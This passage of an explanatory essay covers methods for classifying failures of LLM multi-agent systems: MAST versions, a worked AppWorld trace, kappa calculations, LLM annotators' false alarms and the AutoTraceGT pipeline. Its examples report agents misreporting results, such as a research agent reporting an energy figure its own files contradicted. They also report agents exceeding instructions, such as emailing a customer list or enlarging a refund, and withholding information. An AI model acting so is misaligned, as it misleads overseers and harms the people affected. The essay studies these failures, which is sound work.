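People who cite MAST don't always cite the same version of the taxonomy. An earlier workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, reports 18 failure modes in four categories. Later versions have no separate category for one of the four, "organizational breakdowns". The March 2025 version has 14 modes in three categories and calls the taxonomy MASFT. A revision in April renamed it MAST and added two more systems.

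| Version | Runs counted | Systems | Modes | First category (%) | Inter-agent misalignment (%) | Task verification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper | Over 150 tasks | 5 | 18 | – | – | – |
| March 2025 | 151 | 5 | 14 | 37.2 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| April 2025 | About 200 | 7 | 14 | 41.8 | 36.9 | 21.3 |
| October 2025 | 1,642 | 7 | 14 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 23.5 |

The share of verification failures fell by a third between March and April, while the names of the 14 modes stayed the same. The researchers had added different systems and tasks, and because the shares must total 100%, one category can shrink only because others grow. The drop therefore doesn't show that agents had become better at checking their work.

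The first category was called "specification and system design failures" in March, "specification issues" in April, and "system design issues" by October, but it contained the same five modes throughout. The wording matters because readers tend to take a category's name as an explanation. If an agent repeats a step, the trace alone doesn't show that somebody wrote poor instructions, as "specification issues" suggests, or that whoever built the system was responsible, as "system design issues" suggests.

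### One run, coded in full

Cemri and colleagues illustrate inter-agent misalignment with a run from AppWorld, in which a supervisor needs information from a phone app and the agent that operates the app can't log in. The left column below follows their account, and the right column gives examples of open codes an annotator might write.

| What happens | Open code |
|---|---|
| 1. The supervisor tells the phone agent to fetch contact information and gives it an email address as the username. | Passes on login details without checking the format |
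| 2. The phone agent reads in the app's documentation that the username has to be a phone number. | Learns the required format |
| 3. It tries to log in with the email address. | Acts against what it has read |
| 4. The login fails. The phone agent reports this to the supervisor but doesn't mention the format. | Reports the failure without the reason |
| 5. The supervisor doesn't ask what kind of username the app needs. | Doesn't ask why |
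| 6. More attempts to log in fail. | Repeats a failed login |
| 7. The supervisor marks the task as incomplete. | Gives up while a colleague has the answer |

The open codes stay close to the events, and several would fit only this run. The annotator turns them into failure modes by comparing them with codes from other traces. "Reports the failure without the reason" might resemble a code from HyperAgent, where an agent that searches a program finds the faulty file but tells the planner only that the tests still fail. In both cases an agent did not pass on a useful fact, one involving a username and the other a file name, so the annotator labels both as information withholding.

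The choice is less obvious from the supervisor's side, where the annotator can see only that the supervisor lacked a fact it needed. Cemri and colleagues point out that different failures can look the same on the surface. The phone agent might have withheld the format. Or the supervisor might have received it but ignored it, or lost it when the software shortened the conversation. The definitions of the three modes imply that the annotator should choose between them by finding the point where the information stopped.

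| Did the phone agent send the format? | Was it still in the supervisor's context when the supervisor acted? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No | It never arrived | Information withholding |
| Yes | Yes | Ignored other agent's input |
| Yes | No | Loss of conversation history |

In this run the phone agent never sent the format, so the label is withholding. To be sure, the annotator needs the phone agent's own log, which shows whether it had read the documentation. An agent that hadn't read it would have had nothing to withhold, but the messages between the two agents would have looked the same.

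The right fix also depends on this distinction. A developer could address withholding by requiring every agent that reports an error to include what the documentation says about it. That change wouldn't help if the supervisor was already ignoring such reports. If the software was dropping them, the developer would have to change how it shortens conversations.

At least one label besides withholding fits the run. The supervisor could have asked about the username at any point, and Cemri and colleagues fault it for failing to seek clarification. Step 3 may also be a reasoning–action mismatch, if the phone agent wrote "the username should be a phone number" in its reasoning and then entered the email address. The label doesn't fit if the agent only had the documentation in its context and drew no conclusion from it, because there was then no reasoning for the action to contradict.

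Step 6 is harder to label. The definition of step repetition refers to steps that an agent has already completed, and a failed login isn't complete. A careful annotator who reads the definition strictly would leave the label off, but an equally careful one who thinks of the mode as "going round in circles" would apply it. Disagreements like this sent the three annotators back to their definitions, and they could settle this one by adding a few words, such as "including attempts that have already failed in the same way".

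This short exchange has two clear labels and two debatable ones, which helps explain why the March data averaged 2.5 labels per run. Barke and colleagues allow only one critical failure per run, so they would have had to choose one of these labels.

The phone agent reported the app's error but not what it had learned from the documentation. An annotator might also write a memo to ask whether agents generally report results to the agent above them but leave out requirements. The annotator would then look for other runs in which a subordinate agent reads documentation shortly before reporting a failure.

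Information withholding accounts for only 0.85 per cent of the labels in the October data, less than any other mode. It may be rare among these systems, or annotators may have overlooked it. To find it, an annotator, human or machine, has to know what one agent knew and notice that another was never told, which is easy to miss when reading quickly. A repeated step is easier to spot because it appears twice in the trace.

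### Failures that a redesign could fix

Cemri and colleagues concentrated on failures that a better system design could fix, and paid less attention to those that come from the limits of the underlying model. There is a practical case for this, since most people who build multi-agent systems can rewrite the instructions, change which agent reports to which, or add a reviewer, but can't retrain the model.

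In the March version, Cemri and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, comparing multi-agent systems with human organisations. Citing the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents, they say that an organisation of capable people can fail catastrophically if its structure is flawed. They conjecture that better models alone won't remove all 14 failure modes. A more capable phone agent would still not tell its supervisor what it had read if nothing in the system led it to.

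Because of this choice, the category headings correspond to things a developer can change: the set-up, the communication between agents, and the checks on the result. MAST has no failure mode for an agent that makes up a fact or gets a multiplication wrong. If an AG2 agent miscalculates a sum and a second agent approves it, an annotator can label the approval as incorrect verification but has no label for the miscalculation. Such errors do occur in multi-agent runs, and Barke and colleagues needed a category, "invention of new information", for some of them.

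The focus on design also weakens the paper's argument that many failures arise from the interactions between agents more than from the limits of individual agents. Cemri and colleagues set out to collect design faults, so the resulting list can't be independent evidence for that conclusion. Their repair experiments are a fairer test because they change the design and keep the model.

In the March version, the team says it used grounded theory to avoid bias. Its preference for faults that developers can fix is a bias in the ordinary sense, though a defensible one. Charmaz's version of grounded theory suits the project better than a claim of neutrality, because someone with other priorities could code the same 150 traces just as carefully and produce a different taxonomy. A company that trains models, for instance, would want invented facts and bad arithmetic near the top.

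### Separating why a run failed from how it went on

The failure modes in MAST include both causes and symptoms. Failing to ask for clarification is often the reason a run goes wrong. Step repetition is often what an agent does once it is already in trouble, and premature termination describes how the run ends. One bad decision can therefore add to the totals for several modes.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this in their 2026 study of command-line coding agents by asking separate questions about each failed run. To identify the cause, they looked only at the decisive error, the one that determined the eventual failure, and coded what had triggered it. They grouped the triggers by whether the agent had misused information, reached the limit of its capabilities, or run into a condition in its environment. Most of the failures were epistemic, meaning they began with something the agent wrongly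 believed or failed to find out.

The team then coded what each agent did after the point from which it never recovered. Annotators recorded which activity took up most of the remaining steps and whether the agent ever explicitly recognised that something had gone wrong. The team combined the two answers using an ordered list of rules, applying the first that fit, so that each run was assigned exactly one of five patterns. For each pattern, they measured its share of failed runs, how much of the agents' work it wasted, and how many steps typically remained.

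The agent in the refund run never noticed that it had paid the wrong customer. Another agent might make the same guess, realise its mistake, and spend its last 20 steps trying to reverse the payment. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, the two runs have the same cause but different aftermaths. A developer who wants to prevent such payments can group the runs by cause, and one who wants agents to report their mistakes can compare the aftermaths. With MAST, the runs would share some labels and differ in others, but the list would not show which labels concern the cause.

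The scheme depends on hindsight, because annotators know how the run ended when they pick out the decisive error. Zhao and colleagues note that "unrecoverable" means only that they saw no recovery in that run. Another attempt from the same point might have succeeded.

They also distinguish failures that are visible in the agent's behaviour from failures that a reader can recognise only by comparing the run with the task's requirements. An agent that enters the same rejected command six times is an example of the visible kind. ChatDev's chess game is an example of the other kind, because its use of coordinates might look fine to anyone who hadn't read the request for standard notation. Annotators therefore need the full task description beside the trace, or they will find mostly visible failures.

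The 1,794 runs contain more than 63,000 steps, a far larger coding job than the one behind MAST. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, with supporting evidence for each. Two people then independently read every failed run in full, checked the evidence and decided each label. But both saw the drafts, which may sometimes have led them to the same answer. Cemri and colleagues' annotators had no such drafts when they built their list.

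### Coding what researchers write about agents

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built Act-ONOMY, a taxonomy of agent behaviour, by coding sentences from published papers rather than execution traces. In these sentences, researchers describe what their agents do. The team collected 780 sentences from 35 papers and set aside 116 of them, from seven papers, for testing. Removing off-topic papers left 565 sentences from 20 papers for building the taxonomy.

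The researchers took the main headings of their first codebook, such as planning, reasoning and retrieval, from an existing theoretical framework, Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents. They rewrote each entry as a verb and a noun so that all entries had the same form. A language model then suggested a code for each sentence, and six authors accepted the suggestion, renamed it, proposed another code or discarded the sentence. Several rounds of discussion produced a codebook with 146 categories at the most specific level, which a final reorganisation cut to 120.

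The 120 specific categories are grouped into 46 broader kinds of behaviour, and those into ten actions: grounding (exchanging information with users, tools, other agents and the environment), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. When Gao and colleagues applied the codebook to the sentences they had set aside, they needed no new actions and only minor variants of the 46 kinds of behaviour. They describe this as initial saturation for the ten actions, but did not expect saturation for the 120 specific categories.

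Caution about those 120 specific categories is justified because the final codebook retains 158 of the sentences, or about 1.3 per category, so many categories must rest on a single sentence. Some of the middle-level entries have no sentences and are included to fit the theory. Gao and colleagues also found that researchers often use "learning" and "reflecting" interchangeably, but they kept the two separate because in the framework only learning leaves a lasting change in the agent. Glaser would have called this forcing, though it does give other researchers stable definitions of the two terms, which the papers themselves don't supply.

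The corpus has its own bias, because researchers tend to describe in papers how an agent is supposed to work. For example, one sentence explains that a component checks whether objectives are truly complete. A taxonomy built from such sentences will cover checking well, but the trace is needed to find out whether the component did check in a given run. The twenty papers are also unlikely to include much detail about severe failures, such as an agent erasing somebody's disk.

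Gao and colleagues then used a language model to apply the taxonomy to 100 runs each from AG2, HyperAgent and SWE-Agent. The AG2 and HyperAgent runs came from those that Cemri and colleagues had released. HyperAgent and SWE-Agent both fix reported bugs, but reasoning made up 24 per cent of HyperAgent's labelled behaviour and 16 per cent of SWE-Agent's, while executing made up 17 and 30 per cent respectively. A profile like this can alert a developer to an agent that acts a lot and reflects very little, but it doesn't show whether any of the actions were mistakes, because the categories are neutral.

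The phone agent's run would look unremarkable in such a profile. The agent retrieves documentation, executes a login, and reports to its supervisor, all ordinary actions that have their own categories. The labelling tool picks out stretches of the trace that indicate a behaviour, so it can't pick out the message about the username format, which was never written.

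## Checking that different annotators apply the categories alike

Two careful annotators could disagree about whether the AppWorld phone agent's failed logins count as step repetition. If such disagreements are common, the count for step repetition depends partly on who labelled the traces, and a developer who compares two versions of an agent may mistake a difference between annotators for a difference between the versions. Researchers check for this by having several people label the same traces independently and measuring how much they agree.

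The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of identical answers, but it can be high just because a failure mode is rare. If the failure occurs in one run in a hundred, two annotators who answer "no" every time without opening a trace will agree on every run.

### Cohen's κ

Cohen's κ measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of identical answers, and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected if each annotator had given as many yeses and as many noes as they actually did, but assigned them at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

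Suppose Ana and Ben each read 100 runs and record whether step repetition occurs.

| Step repetition | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: yes** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **Ana: no** | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 90 runs, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would say yes in 0.25 × 0.25 of the runs and no in 0.75 × 0.75, which makes *p*ₑ 0.625. κ is therefore (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.73.

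They then read the same runs for information withholding, which is much rarer.

| Information withholding | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: yes** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **Ana: no** | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They again agree on 90 runs, but *p*ₑ is now 0.06² + 0.94², or 0.887, and κ is only 0.11. Two people who say no this often would agree on almost 89 runs by chance. They could exceed that by about 11 runs at most, and these annotators exceed it by just over one. The low score is appropriate if the goal is to know which runs contain withholding, because at least one annotator found it in 11 runs and both found it in just one.

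A low κ can result from a category being rare, even when the annotators are careful. If two annotators are each right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the failure is present, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 90.5 per cent of runs however common the failure is. But their κ is 0.76 for a failure that occurs in a quarter of runs and 0.14 for one that occurs in 1 per cent. When the failure is that rare, most of their yeses are mistakes, and they seldom make the same mistake on the same run. Researchers often call a κ between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial", but a fixed scale like this doesn't account for how common the category is.

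The effect occurs regularly in practice. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in online services, two reviewers accepted or rejected 180 proposed failure labels. They gave the same verdict on 97.2 per cent, yet κ was only 0.53, because they accepted nearly everything and so about five disagreements were enough to lower it sharply. κ can even be negative when most answers match. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators gave identical ratings for the form of a summary 78.6 per cent of the time, but κ was −0.11.

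Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which has a different chance baseline from κ and often stays high when one answer dominates. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cautions that nobody observes chance agreement directly. Chance agreement is calculated from a model of how annotators would answer if they had no shared basis for their answers, so replacing κ with AC1 changes what is measured and doesn't correct an error in κ. For a rare failure mode, I think the full table of yes and no answers is more useful than either number.

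### MAST's agreement study

Cemri and colleagues had three annotators refine the definitions in rounds, with five new traces in each. They report an average κ of 0.88 for the final rounds. Resolving the disagreements took about ten hours in total, not counting the labelling.

The result is decent evidence that these three people came to understand the 14 definitions in the same way, but weaker evidence that the written definitions are clear. People who have argued about traces for ten hours share conventions they may never have written down, and a newcomer with only the codebook might still categorize the phone agent's case differently.

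Bringing in a new annotator is a better test of the codebook. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which builds a taxonomy from published papers and GitHub reports, agreement was low at first (κ of roughly 0.3 to 0.4), largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. Later, a second annotator practised on separate cases and then labelled 280 items without seeing anyone else's labels. κ ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, depending on what the annotator had to decide. Another option is to report agreement from before any discussion. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators independently identified the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for more than two annotators, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step before they settled their differences.

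Cemri and colleagues kept revising until agreement was high, and *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) automates a similar rule, with four language models as annotators and a target κ of 0.75. If researchers stop as soon as κ is high enough, a chance sample of easy traces can end the process early. Labelling a fresh sample after the definitions are final avoids this problem. Cemri and colleagues did this with OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems they had not used to build the taxonomy, and κ was 0.79.

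All these samples are small, so the lower κ on the new systems could easily be luck. The team released 21 traces labelled by three people, and 15 of them belong to the original rounds, which leaves six for the new systems. With 14 modes, five traces give 70 yes-or-no decisions and six give 84. If about one answer in six is yes, a κ of 0.88 means two annotators differ on about two decisions in 70, and a κ of 0.79 means they differ on about five in 84.

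The study also provides little evidence about agreement on the rarest modes. If a mode occurs in 2 per cent of runs, ten randomly chosen traces have an 82 per cent chance of not containing it. In that case, the annotators can agree perfectly by marking it absent from every trace.

### False alarms from a language model

Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to label the larger collection, giving it each trace with the MAST definitions. They compared its labels with human experts' labels on traces held out for testing. The model did considerably better when the prompt also included examples that people had labelled.

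| o1's instructions | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 89% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Definitions and examples | 94% | 0.77 | 0.833 | 0.77 |

Recall is the proportion of the experts' labels that the model also gave. Precision is the proportion of the model's labels that the experts also gave. Cemri and colleagues don't report how often the model marked a mode that the experts considered absent, but their other figures allow a rough estimate, assuming they pooled all modes and traces before computing the scores.

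The base rate, *b*, is the proportion of decisions in which the experts marked a mode as present. With examples, the model correctly marked a mode as present in 0.77*b* of all decisions and missed it in 0.23*b*. Since 83.3 per cent of its marks were right, its false alarms were 0.77*b* × (1/0.833 − 1), or about 0.154*b*. Misses and false alarms add up to the 6 per cent of answers that were wrong, so 0.384*b* = 0.06 and *b* is about 16 per cent. False alarms were therefore 2.4 per cent of all decisions, or about 2.9 per cent of those in which the mode was absent.

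The pooling assumption seems reasonable, because the same calculation for the definitions-only row also gives a base rate of about 16 per cent, and it reproduces the published κ in both rows. This base rate makes the accuracy less impressive, since a program that always answered no would have scored about 84 per cent.

Now suppose the model searches 10,000 runs for a failure mode present in 1 per cent of them, with the same recall and false-positive rate.

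| | Mode present | Mode absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model marks it** | 77 | 283 | 360 |
| **Model doesn't mark it** | 23 | 9,617 | 9,640 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Nearly four in five hits are false, so a researcher who counted hits would report a rate of 3.6 per cent instead of the true 1 per cent. Accuracy would rise to 97 per cent and κ would drop to 0.32, even though the model was no better or worse at the task than before.

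The problem gets worse for rarer events. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of online content in which one item per thousand breaks a rule. Even if the labelling model wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of acceptable items, about half of the items it flags are acceptable.

The figure of 283 is rough because the false-positive rate behind it is uncertain. The published scores with examples would fit a test of just six traces, with ten correct marks, three misses and two false alarms. They would also fit larger tests, but if the test had only six traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 10 per cent, or about 30 to 1,000 false hits. The rate probably also varies by mode. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between modes with similar symptoms, and warn that an automated annotator might confuse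 them.

False positives could account for every information-withholding label in MAST's October data. This mode has 0.85 per cent of the labels, which would put it in about 2 per cent of runs at the March average of 2.5 labels per run. A false-positive rate of 2 per cent for this mode, which is lower than the average, would produce that many labels even if no agent had withheld anything.

Whether this matters depends on what the labels are for. A team looking for deleted databases can have someone check the 360 flagged runs, which is far less work than reading 10,000. A team that wants the rate has to correct for the errors, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

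true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the example above, the formula gives (3.6 − 2.9) / (77 − 2.9), or about 1 per cent. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the team had measured that rate as 2.4 per cent, the result would be 1.6 per cent, and at 3.6 per cent it would be zero. For rare failures, the correction works only if people have labelled many runs without the failure.

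Missed failures can distort the count just as badly. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked agents handling customers' transactions and had a recall of only about 0.2. If such a checker flags nothing, no formula can recover the true failure rate from its output, so someone has to label a sample of runs independently.

A new model also needs its own check, even when it applies the same taxonomy. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), a study of when a cheaper agent should consult a stronger model, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to apply MAST to more than 1,600 failed runs. A manual check of 40 runs agreed with the model's choice of main failure mode in 35 (87.5 per cent). All ten runs matched under two of the four conditions, but only seven of ten did for the paper's own method. The paper mentions MAST's 94 per cent for context, but that figure is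 based on 14 yes-or-no questions, most of them answered no, which are easier to agree on than a single main label out of 14.

### Some categories are harder to agree on

A single κ for a whole taxonomy can hide a category that annotators can't apply consistently. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report agreement separately for each category, using 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. They condensed MAST into four categories. Three annotators practised on reference examples, then each labelled every run independently. The table shows the average agreement between pairs of annotators and Fleiss' κ, which extends the idea of κ to more than two people.

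| Category | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a constraint of the task | 93.9% | 0.696 |
| Repeats itself or stalls | 79.2% | 0.374 |
| Leaves a problem in the run unresolved | 86.2% | 0.718 |
| Plan, action and outcome don't match | 88.4% | 0.688 |

Annotators agreed more often about broken constraints than about unresolved problems, yet κ is slightly lower for broken constraints. In the final labels, 82 per cent of runs have a broken constraint and 54 per cent an unresolved problem. When nearly every run has the same failure, two annotators will often both say yes by chance, so κ drops for very common categories as it does for rare ones.

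Repetition differs in that its raw agreement is low as well. A repeated action is easy to see, but annotators have to decide when trying again becomes a failure. Under Luan and colleagues' rule, repetition counts as a failure only once the trace has shown that the current plan can't succeed. A first failed action doesn't count, nor does one justified retry or a retry with new information. The phone agent's case is fairly clear under this rule, since the documentation had already ruled out an email address as the username.

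*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of research agents into 45 patterns. Three experts reached a κ of 0.85 on this taxonomy in the fifth round of labelling. Patterns that concern an agent's thinking are harder to judge than those that leave evidence in its files. For example, one agent reported that a slimmed-down neural network used 596 picojoules of energy, but its own results file gave 1,191.4, the same as for the full network. Two annotators who compare the files will probably agree that the report is wrong.

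Other patterns require a judgement about what a competent researcher would have done. Because of a tenfold error in units, an agent studying batteries concluded that one kind of wear was practically undetectable, which contradicted the paper it was working from. To label this as a lack of scepticism, the annotator has to decide that the agent should have suspected its own code. Fei and colleagues treat the whole group of patterns about depth of thought and adaptability as less certain, but they give no separate κ for it, so the size of the difference is unclear.

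That gap affects their main conclusion, that agents lack a "metacognitive loop" for checking and revising their own work. The most common pattern in the data, in which the agent identifies a flaw in its work but leaves its conclusion unchanged, belongs to the less certain group. An AI judge found it in 660 of 800 runs. This pattern is easier to verify than most of the group, because an annotator can compare the agent's review with its conclusion. A κ for this pattern alone would have made the case much stronger.

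Having more annotators can help with difficult categories. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled 100 runs by teams of agents. They agreed least about whether an agent had made up a value (Fleiss' κ = 0.398), partly because people differ in how much evidence they need to say yes. An automated judge agreed much better with the experts' majority verdict (κ = 0.707). A majority vote evens out individual differences, but it doesn't help when most annotators make the same mistake.

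### When annotators agree and are wrong

Reliability is the extent to which annotators give the same labels, and it doesn't guarantee validity, the extent to which those labels are correct. For example, two annotators who read the phone agent's messages but not its own log could both wrongly conclude that it withheld the username format.

Luan and colleagues' data contain possible cases of this. After the three annotators had finished, a fourth reviewed each full trace with their labels and evidence, and made the final decision. The fourth removed 16 broken-constraint labels that all three had given, and added 123 labels that none of them had, 86 of them for repetition or stalling. The published agreement figures imply that the three had marked repetition or stalling in about a fifth of runs on average, but it appears in more than half of the final labels.

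Either the three annotators or the fourth must have been wrong in those cases. The fourth had more information but worked alone, so nobody measured whether another reviewer would have made the same changes. Low reliability limits validity because two people who give opposite answers about the same run can't both be right. High reliability removes that objection but doesn't show that the answers are correct.

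Tests of language models as annotators have the same problem, since researchers score the models against human labels. If a model had found all 86 added cases of repetition, every one would have counted as a false alarm when compared with the original three annotators' labels. Repairing the supposed fault and running the agent again gives better evidence that a category identifies a real cause.

κ also covers only the categories in the codebook. Two annotators who apply MAST to the refund run might agree on all 14 modes, including that the agent skipped a check. Neither would record that £310 went to the wrong customer, because MAST has no category for it.

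## Having language models do the coding

Language models can create the categories as well as apply them, which makes it affordable to code far more runs. At $25 an hour, the 22 minutes that Barke and colleagues spent on each run would cost about $9. Lu and colleagues paid OpenAI less than four cents per run for open coding, and estimate that a complete codebook costs between $0.74 and $1.91 with GPT-5-mini. Their system, AutoTraceGT, uses language models for every stage of grounded theory. AdaMAST, from the group that developed MAST, also checks whether four models apply the finished codes the same way. In a project at the phone maker OPPO, five models did the open coding and three human experts refined the result.

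### AutoTraceGT, step by step

The open-coding agent reads one run at a time, in chunks of about 50 messages, and carries a short memo from each chunk to the next so that it can follow behaviour that spans them. For every episode it records a code of two to five words, the step numbers, and a passage copied word for word from the log. Lu and colleagues instruct the agent to name a kind of behaviour, such as "re-examines same ground without advancing", rather than just describe the action, as in "requests directory listing repeatedly". They also ban AI jargon such as "hallucination" and tell the agent to rewrite any code that it could have written before reading the log.

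After each batch of 30 runs, the axial-coding agent groups the codes into categories and describes how the categories relate. It lists the codes behind each category and records whether they come from successful runs, failed runs or both. It sets aside codes that don't fit any category.

A manager agent then automates constant comparison by checking the batch's categories against the running codebook. It can add a category to the codebook, merge a new category into an existing one, split a category, or flag a problem. It merges whenever it finds a compatible category, and it logs every decision and the reason for it.

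The algorithm as written stops when the number of additions stays below a threshold. In the experiments, Lu and colleagues instead stopped once additions made up less than 20 per cent of the manager's actions in two consecutive rounds. A final agent then picks a core category and explains why runs fail, using only the codebook and the log of changes.

Here is an invented codebook for the shop owner's agent. It leaves out the relations between categories and uses tiny batches.

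| Round | Categories proposed | What the manager does | Additions | Codebook size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commits before checking; repeats a rejected request; reports unverified success; widens the request when blocked | Adds all four | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 |
| 2 | Guesses between similar records; retries without changes; announces completion early; assumes an email arrived; enlarges a refund to get it accepted; gives up at the first obstacle | Adds "gives up at the first obstacle" and merges the rest | 1 of 6 (17%) | 5 |
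| 3 | Skips a lookup; stops after one error; misreads a reply as success; sends more than the owner asked for | Splits "reports unverified success" into "never looks" and "misreads the reply", and merges the rest | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 |

The pipeline stops here because additions stayed below 20 per cent in rounds 2 and 3. The codebook was still growing, but splits don't count as additions. The code "sends more than the owner asked for" came from a run in which the agent emailed a customer the shop's whole address list. The manager merged it into "widens the request when blocked" because both behaviours go beyond the owner's instruction. The quotation and the log entry remain, but someone who reads only the six category names won't learn that the agent exposed anyone's address.

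A real category also grew by taking in similar ones. While coding runs of SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs, AutoTraceGT added "edit application errors" with nine supporting codes. Over the next nine versions of the codebook, the manager merged ten more proposals into the category, which ended with 84 codes. These include edits to the wrong file, duplicated text and broken syntax. A syntax checker would catch the broken syntax but not a well-formed edit to the wrong file, so a developer might want separate categories for them.

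Lu and colleagues tested whether the preference for merging makes the codebook look saturated too early. They reran the SWE-agent analysis with instructions that weighted adding and merging equally. The average proportion of additions rose only from 12.5 to 12.9 per cent, and the run still met the stopping rule. But the codebook had 26 categories instead of 20, so the instruction affects how finely the pipeline divides failures.

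The stopping rule also limits how much the pipeline reads. Lu and colleagues say their experiments covered more than 7,500 runs from six datasets, although their breakdown adds up to 6,180. On the three larger datasets, with about 2,000 runs each, GPT-5-mini completed a codebook after three to six batches, or 90 to 180 runs. Cemri and colleagues coded about as many by hand, so rare failures are just as easy to miss with the pipeline.

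Lu and colleagues chose 20 per cent because it was the lowest threshold at which coding finished within a reasonable budget on every dataset. They acknowledge that their rule is not the same as theoretical saturation. When they halved the threshold on the SWE-agent data, GPT-4.1-mini needed seven more batches on average. Someone looking for rare failures would do better to ignore the rule and keep reading. At their prices, open coding all 2,000 runs in one of these datasets with GPT-5-mini would cost roughly $9 to $13.

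The standard version picks its batches at random, so it also leaves out theoretical sampling. Lu and colleagues tried choosing runs according to the current codebook, which took longer to reach the stopping point but left fewer categories with only a few examples. They kept random sampling because it was simpler and no method was consistently better.

### Repeating the analysis

To test whether AutoTraceGT gives consistent results, Lu and colleagues ran it three times for each combination of three datasets and four OpenAI models, using different agent runs each time. They converted the codebooks into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is higher for closer meanings and has a maximum of 1. Codebooks from the same combination had a median similarity of 0.929, compared with 0.791 for codebooks from different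 combinations.

This similarity is good evidence that repeats cover similar topics, but weaker evidence that they contain the same categories, because the measure compares the average position of each codebook. The codebooks with 20 and 26 categories had a similarity of 0.957, higher than most repeats. A single rare category could therefore appear in one codebook and be missing from another with almost no effect on the score.

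Lu and colleagues also found that codebooks different models produced from the same dataset overlapped more than codebooks from different datasets, even when the same model had produced both. The categories therefore depend on the traces and not only on the model. However, all four models belong to OpenAI's GPT family. When the team tried Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the SWE-agent runs, it also reached the stopping point, but with a median of only 11 categories.

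### Overlap with human lists

For three benchmarks, human experts had already listed failure types and explained in their own words why each run failed. Lu and colleagues ran AutoTraceGT with GPT-5-mini on the same runs, then had GPT-5 judge which categories matched the experts' failure types. Recall is the percentage of the experts' failure types that the codebook covers, and precision is the percentage of the codebook's categories that match an expert's failure type. The last column gives the percentage of runs in which at least one category covers the expert's explanation.

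| Benchmark | Runs | Human types | AutoTraceGT categories | Recall | Precision | Explanations matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 100 | 15 | 20 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 82.4 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 50 | 11 | 17 | 73.7 | 63.2 | 58.0 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 50 | 10 | 13 | 90.9 | 88.9 | 87.9 |

These percentages are approximate at best, because some don't follow from the category counts. For example, no whole number of matches out of 15 gives 75 per cent. Recall also makes the GAIA result look better than it is, because the codebook covers nearly three quarters of the human types but misses the expert's explanation in about 21 of the 50 runs.

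Going back over the data in rounds seems to help. When GPT-5-mini wrote a codebook in one pass from as many runs as fitted into its input, recall was between 54.5 and 63.6 per cent, and the codebook matched fewer explanations than the one built in rounds on every benchmark. Part of the difference may come from length, since the one-pass codebooks had only 10 to 12 categories and so fewer chances to match. On ALFWorld, the one-pass codebook had higher precision, at 70 per cent against 60.

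Because one OpenAI model was judging the work of another, Lu and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgments by having two graduate students judge 100 pairs of categories without seeing its answers. The students agreed with GPT-5 (κ = 0.66 and 0.76) about as well as they agreed with each other (κ = 0.74). Both students disagreed with GPT-5 on eight pairs, and in seven of those they found a match that it had rejected. The true overlap with the human lists is therefore probably higher than the table shows, and some categories that look new probably have a human counterpart.

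GPT-5 found no counterpart in the human list for 17 of the 50 categories. These include categories for the inactive ALFWorld agents, the GAIA agents that never carried out their new plans, and WebShop agents that switched rapidly between paging through results and restarting the search without using anything they had seen. In the human list, such WebShop runs fall under "inefficient plan" along with other kinds of wasted effort that need different fixes.

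The two students reviewed all 17 categories and judged that each described a real behaviour. They agreed that 14 were failures and that the other three were behaviours that tend to accompany failure. Their evidence included the pipeline's memos, which may have made its categories more persuasive, but the quotations let them check that each behaviour occurred. 17 out of 17 is a strong result for categories that a cheap model wrote without supervision.

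The explanations from the last stage are plausible too. On all three benchmarks, the core category describes an agent that no longer uses feedback. In τ-bench, successful agents established the customer's identity, the relevant records and the payment status before doing anything irreversible. Failed agents often acted before establishing these facts, as the refund agent did. Lu and colleagues also used the codebooks to predict failure from the first half of a run, with mixed results.

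### AdaMAST and its agreement test

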